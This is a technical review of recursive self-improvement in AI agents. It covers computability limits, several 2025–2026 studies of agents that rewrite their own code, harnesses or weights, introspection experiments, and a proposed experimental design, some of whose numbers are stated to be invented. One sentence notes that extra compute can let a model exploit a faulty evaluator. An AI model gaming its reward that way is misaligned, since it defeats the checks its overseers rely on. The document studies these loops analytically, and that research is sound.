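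Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system there is a number c such that the system can't prove K(x) > c for any particular string x, even though the inequality holds for nearly every long string. Here K(x) is the complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. His argument uses a program that searches through all the system's proofs until it finds one that some string has a complexity above n bits, and then prints that string. If the program needs 10,000 bits for the search and 14 bits to write n = 11,000, it is 10,014 bits long. Any string it printed would have a complexity of at most 10,014 bits, although the proof puts it above 11,000. A sound system can't contain such a proof, so the search never ends.

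Chaitin's theorem implies that a loop that tries to shorten its own code may never be able to prove that it has found the shortest version. The theorem does not stop the loop from finding shorter versions.

A closed loop can also add only a little complexity to the program it starts from. If the loop is a fixed program that receives nothing from outside, the original program and the number t are enough to regenerate the version it reaches after t rounds. That version's Kolmogorov complexity therefore exceeds the original's by at most about log₂ t bits plus a constant, and log₂ t is only about 20 for a million rounds.

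Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that a predictor that can learn every computable sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits, even with unlimited compute and data. This is because, for any predictor, we can build a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of what the predictor predicts. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and one instruction to flip the bit, so the predictor gets every bit wrong on a sequence barely more complex than itself.

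Together, these bounds limit what a closed loop can produce. If the original program has a complexity of a million bits, no number of rounds we could ever run would produce a predictor for every sequence with a complexity of up to two million bits. But a loop doesn't need to predict every sequence, and Legg also shows that a predictor can learn some sequences vastly more complex than itself.

Kolmogorov complexity, like Shannon's measure of information, ignores computing time, so it is a poor measure of ability. With a fixed random seed, the rules of Go and AlphaZero's training code are enough to regenerate the trained network. The trained network is therefore hardly more complex than the untrained program, though it plays much better. New data can raise a system's complexity, so a loop that does reach the ceiling on complexity lacks outside information.

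### The introspection threshold conjecture

Zhang and colleagues combine Kleene's theorem with von Neumann's threshold to propose a condition for sustained self-improvement. Their introspective program reads its own text e, simulates itself for at most T steps, scores the record of the simulation with an evaluator V, and passes the score and the text to a modifier M, which writes the next version:

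e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T is the simulator. The next version then does the same to itself. The horizon T must be finite, because Kleene's theorem in its usual form requires a procedure that always finishes, and a simulation without a limit might not finish. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture, but add that this doesn't guarantee better performance, which also depends on the evaluator, the modifier and the objective.

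The paper applies Kleene's theorem in a form that doesn't quite give the program a self-improvement loop needs. Let g be the whole procedure of simulating, evaluating and modifying. The paper's equation, φ_ω ≃ φ_g(ω), describes a program ω that behaves exactly like its own modified version, so the modification would achieve nothing. The loop needs a program ω that outputs g(ω), and the first form of Kleene's theorem supplies one, so the gap is easy to repair.

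Such a program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of modifications (Theorem A1). The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that counts through all possible texts until it reaches the right one. Finding a particular 1,000-bit text this way could take about 2 × 10³⁰¹ steps, so the theorem does not provide a practical way for a loop to improve.

As stated, A1 also seems too strong. The paper defines each step as the result of running the modifier and evaluator that the program already contains, so each program has only one possible series of successors. If the modifier always returns the text unchanged, the program never changes. The proof works if someone may choose a new modifier and evaluator along the way, but the definitions don't allow that.

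Theorem A2 is the basis for the claim that introspection is necessary. It concerns systems capable of complete directed self-modification, meaning they can work out and make any chosen edit to any part of their code while leaving the rest unchanged. One such edit changes nothing, and to make it, the system must be able to write out all of its own code as its next version. Since it can't contain a literal copy of its code, it must rebuild the code from a stored description, much as a quine does.

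The argument depends on several assumptions that working loops don't have to satisfy:

- *Self-containment.* The system may not receive any of its own code from outside. Zhang and colleagues count a hardware instruction that returns the program's text as outside help, so an agent that reads its harness from files would probably not qualify, even if it ran without people.
- *Complete, directed modification.* The system must be able to make every possible edit and must compute each one itself. A loop can improve for a long time by editing only some of its parts, or by trying random changes and keeping those that score well.
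- *Writing out the whole successor.* The proof treats an edit as producing a complete new text. A program that overwrites one part of its own memory leaves the rest unchanged without having to describe it.

The finite horizon lets the evaluator always reach a verdict, but only about the first T steps. Theorem A3 applies Rice's theorem to show that without such a limit, no evaluator can correctly judge every possible successor. The theorem's measure of utility depends only on a program's results, so it doesn't cover a change that produces the same results faster.

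A2 therefore shows that one demanding form of self-modification requires a self-description, but not that a loop without one will stall. Whether current language models meet the conjecture's conditions is an empirical question.

### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, drops the requirement for proof. It rewrites the code of AI agents that write software, tests the results on benchmarks and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. A test gives less certainty than a proof, but the remaining risk can be small, and a self-improvement loop can calculate it.

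Suppose a loop must reject any version that fails more than 2% of tasks. If it tests each version on n fresh tasks drawn at random and accepts only those that solve them all, a version that bad passes with probability below 0.98ⁿ. With 149 tasks, this is below 5%. To keep the total risk below 5% over ten rounds of one candidate each, the loop needs 263 tasks per round, and for 1,000 rounds it needs 491. The number of tasks per round grows so slowly that the need for certainty doesn't force the loop to stop. However, the tasks must resemble those the system will face later, and the loop can't reuse them.

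*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee. A program learned a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher for answers, and had to decide when it no longer needed the teacher. In one setting, most examples came from a narrow set of inputs, so the program rarely saw the examples it needed to work out the rest of the rule. With a statistical test that had a 2% error limit, the program could stop asking the teacher in 91% of trials, and the program's error never exceeded the limit. When it had to wait until the examples it happened to see completely determined the rule, it could stop in only 5% of trials.

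Proof took far fewer answers when Lu gave the program a list of questions guaranteed to determine the rule. The program then needed an average of 12, compared with 953 for the statistical test. But no general procedure can produce such a list for every family of rules, because that procedure could be used to solve the halting problem.

Lu also answers a broader argument for a ceiling on self-improvement. Computability theory sorts problems into classes by whether a program with given resources could solve them in unlimited time. A single fixed program could simulate the whole loop, however often the loop rewrites itself, including its improver. Self-rewriting alone therefore can't move the loop into a higher class or let it solve the halting problem.

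But staying in one class puts no practical limit on improvement, because the class doesn't depend on speed, memory or the effort of finding a solution. In one of Lu's examples, an agent has a slow method that solves every case of a problem. It works through the cases in order and stores the answers, so the number of cases it can answer quickly grows without limit, although every version belongs to the same class. Similarly, a benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so some program scores 100% by storing all the answers. Computability theory can't be used to rule out a higher score, only to show that no general method is guaranteed to find the program that achieves it.

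### From a theorem to a plateau

Rice's theorem applies to every program, so it holds in every round of a self-improvement loop. It therefore can't explain by itself why a loop improves for two rounds and stalls in the third. Anyone who cites such a theorem as the cause also has to say what changed, and that change often falls under one of the other explanations, compute or reward.

| Result | What would have to change by round three | Explanation it then supports |
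|---|---|---|
| No general shortcut to a program's result | New versions take too long to test | Too little compute |
| Rice's theorem | The evaluator can't recognise the improvements that remain | A fault in the reward |
| Löb's theorem | The loop reaches the bottom of its ladder of proof systems | A structural limit on trust |
| Legg's bound for closed loops | Further gains need more information than the loop started with | Lack of outside information |
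| Theorem A2 | The system's description of itself no longer covers what must change | A limit on self-description |

Löb's theorem comes closest to predicting the round in which a loop stalls, since a loop that began with S₃ would run out of weaker systems after three successors. But this could happen only in a loop that proves its successors trustworthy before accepting them. The training, harness and research loops described earlier rely on tests instead.

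The best candidate for a limit on self-description is a system outgrowing its capacity to describe itself. Suppose a harness starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by half in each round, while the model that edits it can work reliably with 40,000. The harness has 30,000 tokens after the first round and 45,000 after the second. In round three, the model can no longer take in the whole harness and starts to miss how one part affects another.

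Liu and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Position* that the self-improvement processes of current agents are often rigid and struggle to keep up as the agents become more capable. They think an agent must learn to assess and adapt its own learning process. The paper argues for a research direction and doesn't test whether lacking this ability is why agents fall behind. A rigid process could also fall behind because its tasks or evaluator were out of date.

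It is mathematically possible for a system to keep a complete description of itself as it grows. A quine's template grows along with the program, so the description stays complete at any size. If real systems' self-descriptions become incomplete as the systems grow, the cause is a limit of present designs, such as a short context window.

An improver that has its own complete text may still not have enough, because it also needs to know what a change will do. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and one with 40 parts has 780. If the improver has to understand these interactions, its task can grow much faster than the code. Testing can make up for some missing understanding, but only if the improver still proposes enough good changes to test.

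This version of the explanation makes two predictions that don't follow from the theorems alone. A loop that starts with a larger or more tangled system should stall after fewer rounds. Simplifying a stalled system without changing its behaviour should restart the loop, even with the same evaluator, compute and outside information.

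## Testing for a limit on self-description in present AI systems

A language model can discuss its own architecture fluently without being able to look up any of its weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang need strong assumptions to prove that self-description is necessary, but they argue that three gaps of this kind may keep present systems from sustained self-improvement.

### The gaps in language models

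Everything a bare language model does depends on its weights, but the model only receives and returns text, so it can neither read nor change them. An agent can read and rewrite its harness, but it usually calls the model as a separate service. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give the example of the Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own orchestration code but not the model. Such an agent is still limited by its frozen model. However, the models in *Self-WSP* did edit their own weights, although they never got better at it.

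Language models also have a limited depth of computation, because a Transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one such pass, at limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that constant-depth circuits can handle. Most computer scientists believe that simulating an arbitrary program lies outside this class. Models partly escape the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token becomes input for the next pass. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reply that a model following the steps it has written is not simulating its own weights.

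This gap matters less for an agent that can use a computer. One pass of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 billion arithmetic operations, so a model that wrote out one operation per token would need 16 billion tokens to work out its own next token. An agent that has the weights in a file can instead run a second copy of the model and get the same answer in a fraction of a second. It needs access to the weights and enough compute to run them, and the depth of a single pass hardly matters.

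The third gap is that a model's reports about itself may not come from the states they describe. A model that writes "I'm not sure" may be repeating how people express doubt in similar contexts. An improver can rely on such a report only if the report changes when the underlying state does. Ferrando and colleagues found features inside a model that separate people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. Changing these features changed how often the model made things up, which is some evidence of a usable internal signal. But this finding doesn't show that the model's statements about its knowledge come from the same features.

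Like the theorems, these gaps apply from the first round, so they don't by themselves explain why a loop improves and then stalls. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also describe model collapse as a separate cause of stalling that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

### How long a useful description has to be

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that a model's weights are far too large for its context window, the text it can take in at once. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each and a context of a million tokens. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the weights would fill

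(8 × 10⁹ × 16) / (10⁶ × 17) ≈ 7,500 contexts

One context can hold about a million weights, or 0.013% of the model. Even with each weight rounded to 4 bits, the model would fill about 1,900 contexts.

The model therefore can't read all of itself at once, but it may not need to. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that a self-description need not be a literal copy of every weight. A change to the weights can also be much shorter than the weights themselves. Listing new values for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16.8 million numbers, but a common fine-tuning shortcut is to add the product of one column and one row, which takes 8,192 numbers, or about 7,700 tokens. A program can search the rest of the file and return only the few figures specified in the model's query.

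Harnesses are smaller still. The largest tool built by the loop in *Agentic Harness Engineering* has 1,364 lines, which fits easily in a modern model's context window. An agent that edits only its harness therefore usually avoids this problem.

Short descriptions leave things out. For example, a table of pass rates by type of task takes a few hundred tokens and shows where a system fails, but not why. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang warn that edits based on such a summary could damage behaviour that the summary omits. How much detail an improver needs depends on the next improvement, and comparing file sizes can't determine it.

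### What models know about their own behaviour

Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably, or with less computation, than an outsider observing the same states. Without that advantage, an improver could study its target just as well from outside.

Binder and colleagues tested for such an advantage by asking models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether their answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They fine-tuned two models, M1 and M2, on the same examples of M1's behaviour. On new prompts, M1 predicted itself significantly better than M2 predicted it. M1 still predicted itself accurately after the researchers changed its behaviour. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

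An experiment like this needs a check in the other direction, because M1 might just be better at predicting in general. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with which model i predicts model j, then

self-advantage = ½ × [(a₁₁ − a₂₁) + (a₂₂ − a₁₂)]

Suppose M1 predicts both models with 50% accuracy and M2 predicts both with 40%. M1 beats M2 by 10 points at predicting M1, but M2 is 10 points worse than M1 at predicting itself, so the self-advantage is zero.

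Song and colleagues tested 21 language models and found no evidence that they have special access to themselves. They compared the probabilities each model gives to sentences with its answers to direct questions about the same language. If models had special access, each one's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they matched no better. The agreement between any two models depended on how alike they were overall. In a separate experiment, models estimated the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, no better for themselves than for another model.

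The two sets of results are compatible. Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves and Song's had not, so a model may contain the relevant information but not use it without training. M1's advantage may also be due simply to similarity, since M1 resembles itself more closely than M2 does. A near-copy of M1 might have predicted it just as well.

Anthropic's experiments test more directly whether internal states cause the reports. Jack Lindsey added a chosen concept's activity pattern to a running model, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because he chose the concept, imitation of human talk can't easily explain a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about a fifth of trials at the best setting, and success depended heavily on the prompt and the layer where the pattern was added. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a "J-space",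 a part of the model's internal activity that seems to serve as a shared workspace for reasoning and self-monitoring before the model writes anything.

Noticing an internal state is less useful for self-improvement than being able to act on it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect patterns inserted into their internal activity, but the models still failed to resist the patterns' effects. Li and colleagues found that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. These results are evidence of partial self-knowledge, but a model could predict its own answers perfectly and still be unable to identify which change would improve them.

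### Organon's plateaus

Agents that revise their own working methods offer more direct evidence about loops. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for better programs and can rewrite almost every part of that search. It can change how it picks programs to build on, what it tells the worker agents that write new ones, and what it remembers. The official scoring method and the limit of 100 attempts per task stay fixed. They ran the agent once on each of 21 tasks in algorithm design, graphics-chip code, mathematics and computer systems.

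Several long plateaus ended after the agent revised its search:

| Task | Attempts without real progress | Revision before progress resumed | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing 11 points in a triangle | 35 | Set each new candidate's computing time from its parent's budget | Compute |
| Minimising an autocorrelation | 41 | Gave workers the source code of the strongest other candidates | Information already in the loop |
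| Planning a cleaning route | 20 | Stopped concentrating on the leading candidate, then combined two programs | Variety |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 17 | Stored the best arrangement as numbers and passed it on | Memory |

The agent had to diagnose its own search to make these revisions, so some form of self-description played a part. But every revision also added something else that could have restarted progress by itself.

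The timing is weak evidence too. If attempts were independent draws from an unchanging pool, a record set at attempt 50 would still stand after 35 more attempts with probability 50/85, or 59%, so plateaus of this length are ordinary. The agent also made a median of 11 revisions per run, or about one every nine attempts, so almost any new record would come soon after a revision. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision, but that revision came after a median of only four attempts. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that timing does not identify a cause.

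Their comparison with three other search methods gives mixed results. With the same model and number of attempts, Organon beat all three on each of ten programming-contest tasks, and its average was 20.5% higher than the strongest method's. But the number of attempts doesn't include the compute the agent spent studying and rewriting itself. On the triangle and circle problems, where Organon got past two of its plateaus, two of the methods with less freedom to revise themselves found better solutions.

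Self-inspection was most clearly useful on a task about sorting items by weighing them, where the agent found that a rule for keeping candidates was reversed and had kept the five weakest. The scores alone did not show the error. The agent found it by checking what the rule had done, then revived a discarded candidate from which the final winner descended. A loop with no record of its own behaviour could have kept discarding good candidates without anyone noticing.

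### Removing the records or fixing the improver

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. Its agent edits its own code for ten generations without seeing any benchmark task or score. It reads records of earlier self-modifications, including the reasoning, tool calls, outcomes and code changes. In one case, a search tool shortened long lines by cutting out the middle, which could hide the matching text. The next generation found this problem in the records and changed the tool to centre each excerpt on the match.

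Each search produces two final agents, and their average success rate rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Yang and colleagues then removed the records in one version. In another, the initial agent made every edit, so improvements to the agent could not help it edit better. They tested the results on 120 software-repair tasks:

| Version | With GPT-5.6 models | With DeepSeek V4 models |
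|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No records of earlier modifications | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The full version did best with both sets of models, but removing the records led to only 5 fewer successes out of 240 task results with one set and 7 fewer out of 240 with the other. These differences could easily be due to chance, because a success rate near 80% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and each version had only one search.

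Even a larger difference would not have isolated the effect of self-description. The records also serve as memory, and they let each of the two lineages copy tools from the other. The agents without records could still read their own code. One model edited the harness while a smaller model from the same family ran the benchmark tasks, so the larger model was describing a harness that it would not use on those tasks.

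In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from letting the improver change. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does tasks and the improver, which edits the program. They ran versions with a fixed and an editable improver five times each for 100 rounds on two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Making the improver editable raised the median test score from 0 to 0.710 on paper prediction and from 0.213 to 0.372 on reward design.

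The zero is misleading because the initial agent failed to give its verdicts in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. Instructions also mattered. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine kept a fixed step for deciding what to improve, which its developers had tailored to these jobs. It scored 0.590 and 0.348, neither significantly below the hyperagent's scores.

A transfer experiment shows that the improver itself had got better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved parts of the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and held the improver fixed for 50 rounds. Moving only the improver produced a gain of 0.620, almost the same as the 0.630 from moving everything. Moving only the part that does tasks produced a gain of 0.100, and there was no gain when they moved neither.

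This is good evidence that a loop can improve its improver, but both versions could read the program's code and past results from the start. The difference between them was permission to edit. The evolved improvers had also built themselves a log of scores and a lasting memory. According to one entry, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. Such a note gives the system a description of itself, but it also serves as memory and feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these made the improver better.

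### Predicting what an edit will do

The loop in *Agentic Harness Engineering* measures how well an improver can foresee the effects of its own edits. Before each round, the agent that edits the harness names the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. The next round's results on 89 command-line tasks show whether it was right. These are the averages over nine rounds:

| Prediction | Named tasks that changed as predicted | Same, by random guessing | Actual changes that the agent named | Same, by random guessing |
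|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Breakages | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted fixes about five times as well as chance, and breakages about twice as well as chance. The paper concludes that the agent can justify an edit but can't reliably predict what the edit will break.

The fivefold advantage probably overstates what the agent knew. The random guesses seem to cover all 89 tasks, including those the harness already solved, which no edit could fix. On these figures, about six tasks went from failing to passing in each round, and the agent predicted that about nine would. If about 22 tasks were failing, nine random picks from them would be right 26% of the time and would find 43% of the fixes. The agent's 33.7% and 51.4% are only a little better, so most of its advantage may have come from knowing which tasks had failed.

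The agent named about five tasks per round that it expected to break, and it was right about one of them every other round. Nobody could have predicted some of the breakages. The loop ran each task twice, and a task that succeeds 80% of the time has a 23% chance of passing both runs in one round and failing at least one in the next, even with no change to the harness.

Still, the parts of the harness affected one another in ways the agent had not planned for. Three of the evolved components raised the score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points when the developers added each one alone to the original harness. These gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the evolved memory alone scored 63.3%, against 53.3% for the complete harness, apparently because several components made the agent repeat the same checks. An improver that understood these interactions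 could have left out some of the components.

We would expect poor foresight if self-description limited the loop, but also if harnesses were hard for anyone to predict. GPT-5.4 filled every role, so we can't tell whether another model, or a person with the same logs, would have foreseen more breakages.

An earlier version of the loop did plateau at 75.3%. In a blog post about *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the developers blame their own instructions, which told the agent what kinds of component to prefer and led it to put 78% of its edits into a single layer. They removed this advice, ran each task twice so that the agent could compare a success with a failure, and had it read a summary of the results first. The next run reached 77.0%. The agent could already read its target's files, so better instructions and feedback are more likely to explain the gain than fuller access. But the gain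 is only one or two tasks out of 89 and could be noise.

### Whether models improve themselves better than others do

If self-knowledge helped, a model should write better updates for itself than other models write for it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for this comparison. Seven models wrote harness updates for three of the seven on three benchmarks, all with the same prompts and budget.

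The choice of model to write the updates made little difference. On any benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, both wrote essentially the same five-step procedure, and each version raised Opus's score from 0.67 to 1.

Their full table of results also shows how each model did with its own updates. In nine comparisons, a model did best with its own updates only once, while chance alone would give 9/7, or about 1.3. We can extend the self-advantage formula to the three models that both produced and used updates by subtracting their average score with one another's updates from their average score with their own. The difference is +0.5 points on software repair, −0.5 on tool use and +1.0 on a mixed set of tasks that reward reusable skills.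 These average 0.3 points, while a single pass rate near 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points.

These results show no sign that sharing weights with the target helps an improver. But noise could hide a small advantage, especially since the scores include tasks from early in each run, before the harness had changed much. The experiment also gave every improver the same kind of description, transcripts of the target's attempts. After reading a thousand lines about the target's behavior, an improver may gain little from any information its shared weights give it about the target.

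Lin and colleagues also found a kind of stall that better updates might not fix. On the skills benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill from its harness in only 25% of attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. In one attempt it picked the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, which the software rejected. It followed the skills it did load 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. Without this information, an improver could keep writing good skills that have no effect. With it, the improver could make skills load automatically, or conclude that the model needs training instead. This short, specific description of the target model would help the improver more than a million of the target's weights would.

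### The twin test

In the cleanest test, two agents each try to improve themselves and each other. They do this with a true description of the agent being improved, a false one or none, so the two kinds of target and three kinds of description give six conditions. The agents' models come from the same training recipe with different random seeds, and their harnesses differ but are equally long. The agents should start with the same score. Because both agents work on both targets, a better improver or an easier target can't be mistaken for self-knowledge.

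Everything else has to stay the same:

- The description should contain facts that the improver can't simply read in the files, such as how often the target ignores a skill or which tools interfere with each other. Otherwise, the condition without a description still has one, and the improver can see through the false one.
- All the facts should come from the target's own past runs, so that the description adds no outside information.
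- The false description should be as long and as plausible as the true one. In the condition without a description, the improver gets the same amount of neutral text.
- Every condition gets the same evaluator, feedback, memory and compute. The rule for accepting edits must tolerate noise, because one as strict as Pan's second rule could reject the improvements that a good description makes possible.

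| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The true description helps equally with both targets, and the false one doesn't | The improver lacked knowledge of its target, and it made no difference whether that target was itself |
| Without a description, each agent improves itself more than its twin | The agents have some useful access to their own workings |
| The true description restarts progress on the twin but not on the agent itself | Something specific to self-improvement is in the way |
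| The true and false descriptions help equally | The extra text prompted better work, whatever it said |
| The description makes no difference | The limit lies elsewhere, or the description left out what mattered |

Only the third result would be evidence of a special barrier to self-reference. The first would show an ordinary lack of documentation, which developers could fix by measuring the system and writing down what they found.

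If the true description helps, the improver might still have been able to compute the same facts from the logs itself, given more time. A further condition should test this by giving it the same logs and enough compute to write its own description. If that description helps as much as the supplied one, the loop lacked compute or an instruction to examine the logs.

The test is affordable for harness loops. If repeated searches differ by a standard deviation of 3 points and the smallest effect of interest is also 3 points, each condition needs about 16 searches, or 96 in all. At the $4.03 that Yang and colleagues paid for a DeepSeek search, these would cost about $390, and testing one agent from each on 500 software tasks would add roughly $800. Testing whether a true description shrinks an agent's advantage on itself by 3 points would take twice as many searches, because it compares two differences.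 Loops that retrain the model's weights would cost far more to test, because every search would need its own training run.

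## Combining the tests in one experiment

Because a loop can have two faults at once, an experiment should make changes in pairs as well as one at a time.

### Eleven arms from one checkpoint

Suppose agents are improving a model by adjusting its training recipe, and the model has stalled at 60% on a held-out test. This loop and all its numbers are invented. The experimenter copies the stalled system and continues the copies under eleven conditions, or arms. One arm continues unchanged, four make a single change, and six make two changes at once. There are four possible changes:

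- *Compute.* The model gets 16 times as many rollouts on each task, 256 instead of 16.
- *Verifier.* An exact verifier replaces the old evaluator.
- *Outside data.* Fresh data replaces the same number of tokens of old data.
- *Self-description.* The agents get a true account of how the system behaves, in place of neutral text of the same length.

The arms have to start from the same checkpoint because systems with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver raises the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If we test an old improver on the first system and a new one on the second, the new one looks better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, the paper found only four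 that compared the old and new versions from identical starting points with equal budgets.

The experiment should also change compute and data separately. *EvoLM* (2025) separately varied the number of passes over the training problems and the number of problems, and found that gains levelled off after 4 to 8 passes or 50,000 to 100,000 examples. The compute arm should therefore reuse the old tasks, and the data arm should keep the old number of rollouts and training steps.

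The table gives the simplest prediction of each explanation, along with an invented result.

| Arm | Too little compute | Fault in the reward | Lack of outside information | Limit on self-description | Compute and reward both at fault | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | 60% |
| Compute | Rises | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | 61% |
| Verifier | Flat | Rises | Flat | Flat | Flat | 62% |
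| Data | Flat | Flat | Rises | Flat | Flat | 60% |
| Description | Flat | Flat | Flat | Rises | Flat | 60% |
| Compute and verifier | Rises | Rises | Flat | Flat | Rises | 72% |
| Compute and data | Rises | Flat | Rises | Flat | Flat | 61% |
| Compute and description | Rises | Flat | Flat | Rises | Flat | 61% |
| Verifier and data | Flat | Rises | Rises | Flat | Flat | 62% |
| Verifier and description | Flat | Rises | Flat | Rises | Flat | 62% |
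| Data and description | Flat | Flat | Rises | Rises | Flat | 60% |

Real results would be less tidy. For example, extra compute can lower the true score when the reward is faulty, because it gives the model more chances to exploit the evaluator.

### Two faults that hide each other

In the invented result, compute alone adds 1 point, the verifier alone adds 2, and the two together add 12. If the effects simply added up, the pair would gain 3 points. The other 9 are the interaction:

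72 − 61 − 62 + 60 = 9

This could easily happen in a training loop. Suppose the model solves each of its remaining tasks in 0.5% of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, it finds a correct solution on 8% of those tasks, and with 256 it finds one on 72%. Finding more correct solutions hardly helps with the old evaluator, which can't distinguish them from plausible wrong ones. The exact verifier can, but with 16 rollouts it rarely has a correct solution to accept.

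An experimenter who made only single changes would probably miss this. If repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs per arm give each single gain a standard error of 1.9 points, so gains of 1 and 2 points look like noise. Compute, the reward and outside data would seem to be ruled out, and a structural limit on self-description would appear to be the cause. With five runs per arm, the interaction has a standard error of 2.7 points, so an interaction of 9 points would stand out clearly.

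*StudyBench* (2026) ran five self-improvement methods that try to learn Olympiad-level problem solving from textbooks, using between 8 and 614 GPU-hours. Each one ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. These curves support the conclusion that more compute was not enough with those evaluators and materials. The paper goes further and concludes that compute is not the bottleneck, but the curves would look much the same if the loops lacked both compute and a usable reward.

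Another approach is to make all four changes and then undo them one at a time. If the other two changes still had no effect, the invented loop would score 72% with everything, 62% without the extra compute and 61% without the verifier, so both faults would show. But it misses changes that can replace each other. If either outside examples or a longer search would restart a loop, removing one of them makes no difference. In *SelfSearch*, Yang and colleagues removed the agent's records in one version and froze its improver in another, so the small loss in each version doesn't show what would happen if they did both at once.

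Four factors can also be tested without running all 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight, chosen so that interactions between two factors don't distort the estimated effect of any single factor. For the invented loop, those eight arms would be one with no changes, one for each of the six pairs of changes, and one with all four changes.

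However, this design can't always distinguish one interaction from another. If the arm with all four changes scored 72%, the eight results would fit the account above. They would fit equally well if compute added 5.5 points, the verifier added 6.5, and making only one of the data and self-description changes lowered the score by 4.5. The single-change arms rule out this second explanation, because compute alone gives 61% rather than the 65.5% it implies.

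### Studies that crossed two factors

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, come closest to this experiment in a real loop. A language model spent six rounds improving the harness of a separate coding agent. In some versions it could also rewrite its own harness, and in some it could try a draft edit on a training task before submitting it. These are the coding agent's success rates on 108 new software tasks:

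| Improver | Without trial runs | With trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 39.2% | 39.8% |
| Can edit itself | 31.8% | 41.1% |

Self-editing lowered the score by 7.4 points without trial runs and raised it by 1.2 with them. Someone who had tested only without trial runs might have concluded that the model could not make use of access to its own harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that, without trial runs, noisy results led the model to write wrong lessons into its own instructions.

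The size of the interaction is uncertain. In the 31.8% cell, no round beat the starting harness on the validation tasks, so 31.8% is the starting harness's score, and the same harness scored 34.0% in another evaluation. Each cell also had only one improvement run. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the 8.7-point interaction would have a standard error of 6 points.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared outside information with self-training, using the same training problems, amount of retained data and evaluation for both. They tested 22 competition problems that the starting model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Learning from a stronger model's solutions improved performance on 8 to 11 of them, while three forms of self-training improved it on 0 to 2. They did not also test each method with more compute, so we don't know whether much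 longer self-training would have matched learning from the stronger model.

Changing one factor at a time is harder when one model fills every role. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the same model solves tasks, designs the workflow and judges the results. Training it only on records of solving tasks raised its accuracy as a judge from 73% to 93%. In such a loop, extra training changes the judge too, so every arm without the new verifier should use a frozen copy of the old judge.

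Interactions can also depend on the model. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tools, memory and self-reflection, with model weights fixed. On a question-answering benchmark, adding self-reflection to an agent with tools lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.21 with an 8-billion-parameter model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

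But with the smaller model, a formula that added up the five separate effects predicted left-out combinations better than one that also included every pairwise interaction. The second formula had 16 parameters to fit to 32 scores, which is probably too many. An experimenter should therefore choose one or two likely interactions in advance and give the arms that test them enough runs.

### How much elimination proves

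Bayes' rule shows how far a failed test should change our minds. We multiply the probability of each explanation by the chance that the test would fail if that explanation were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The probabilities here are again invented.

| | Compute | Reward | Outside information | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
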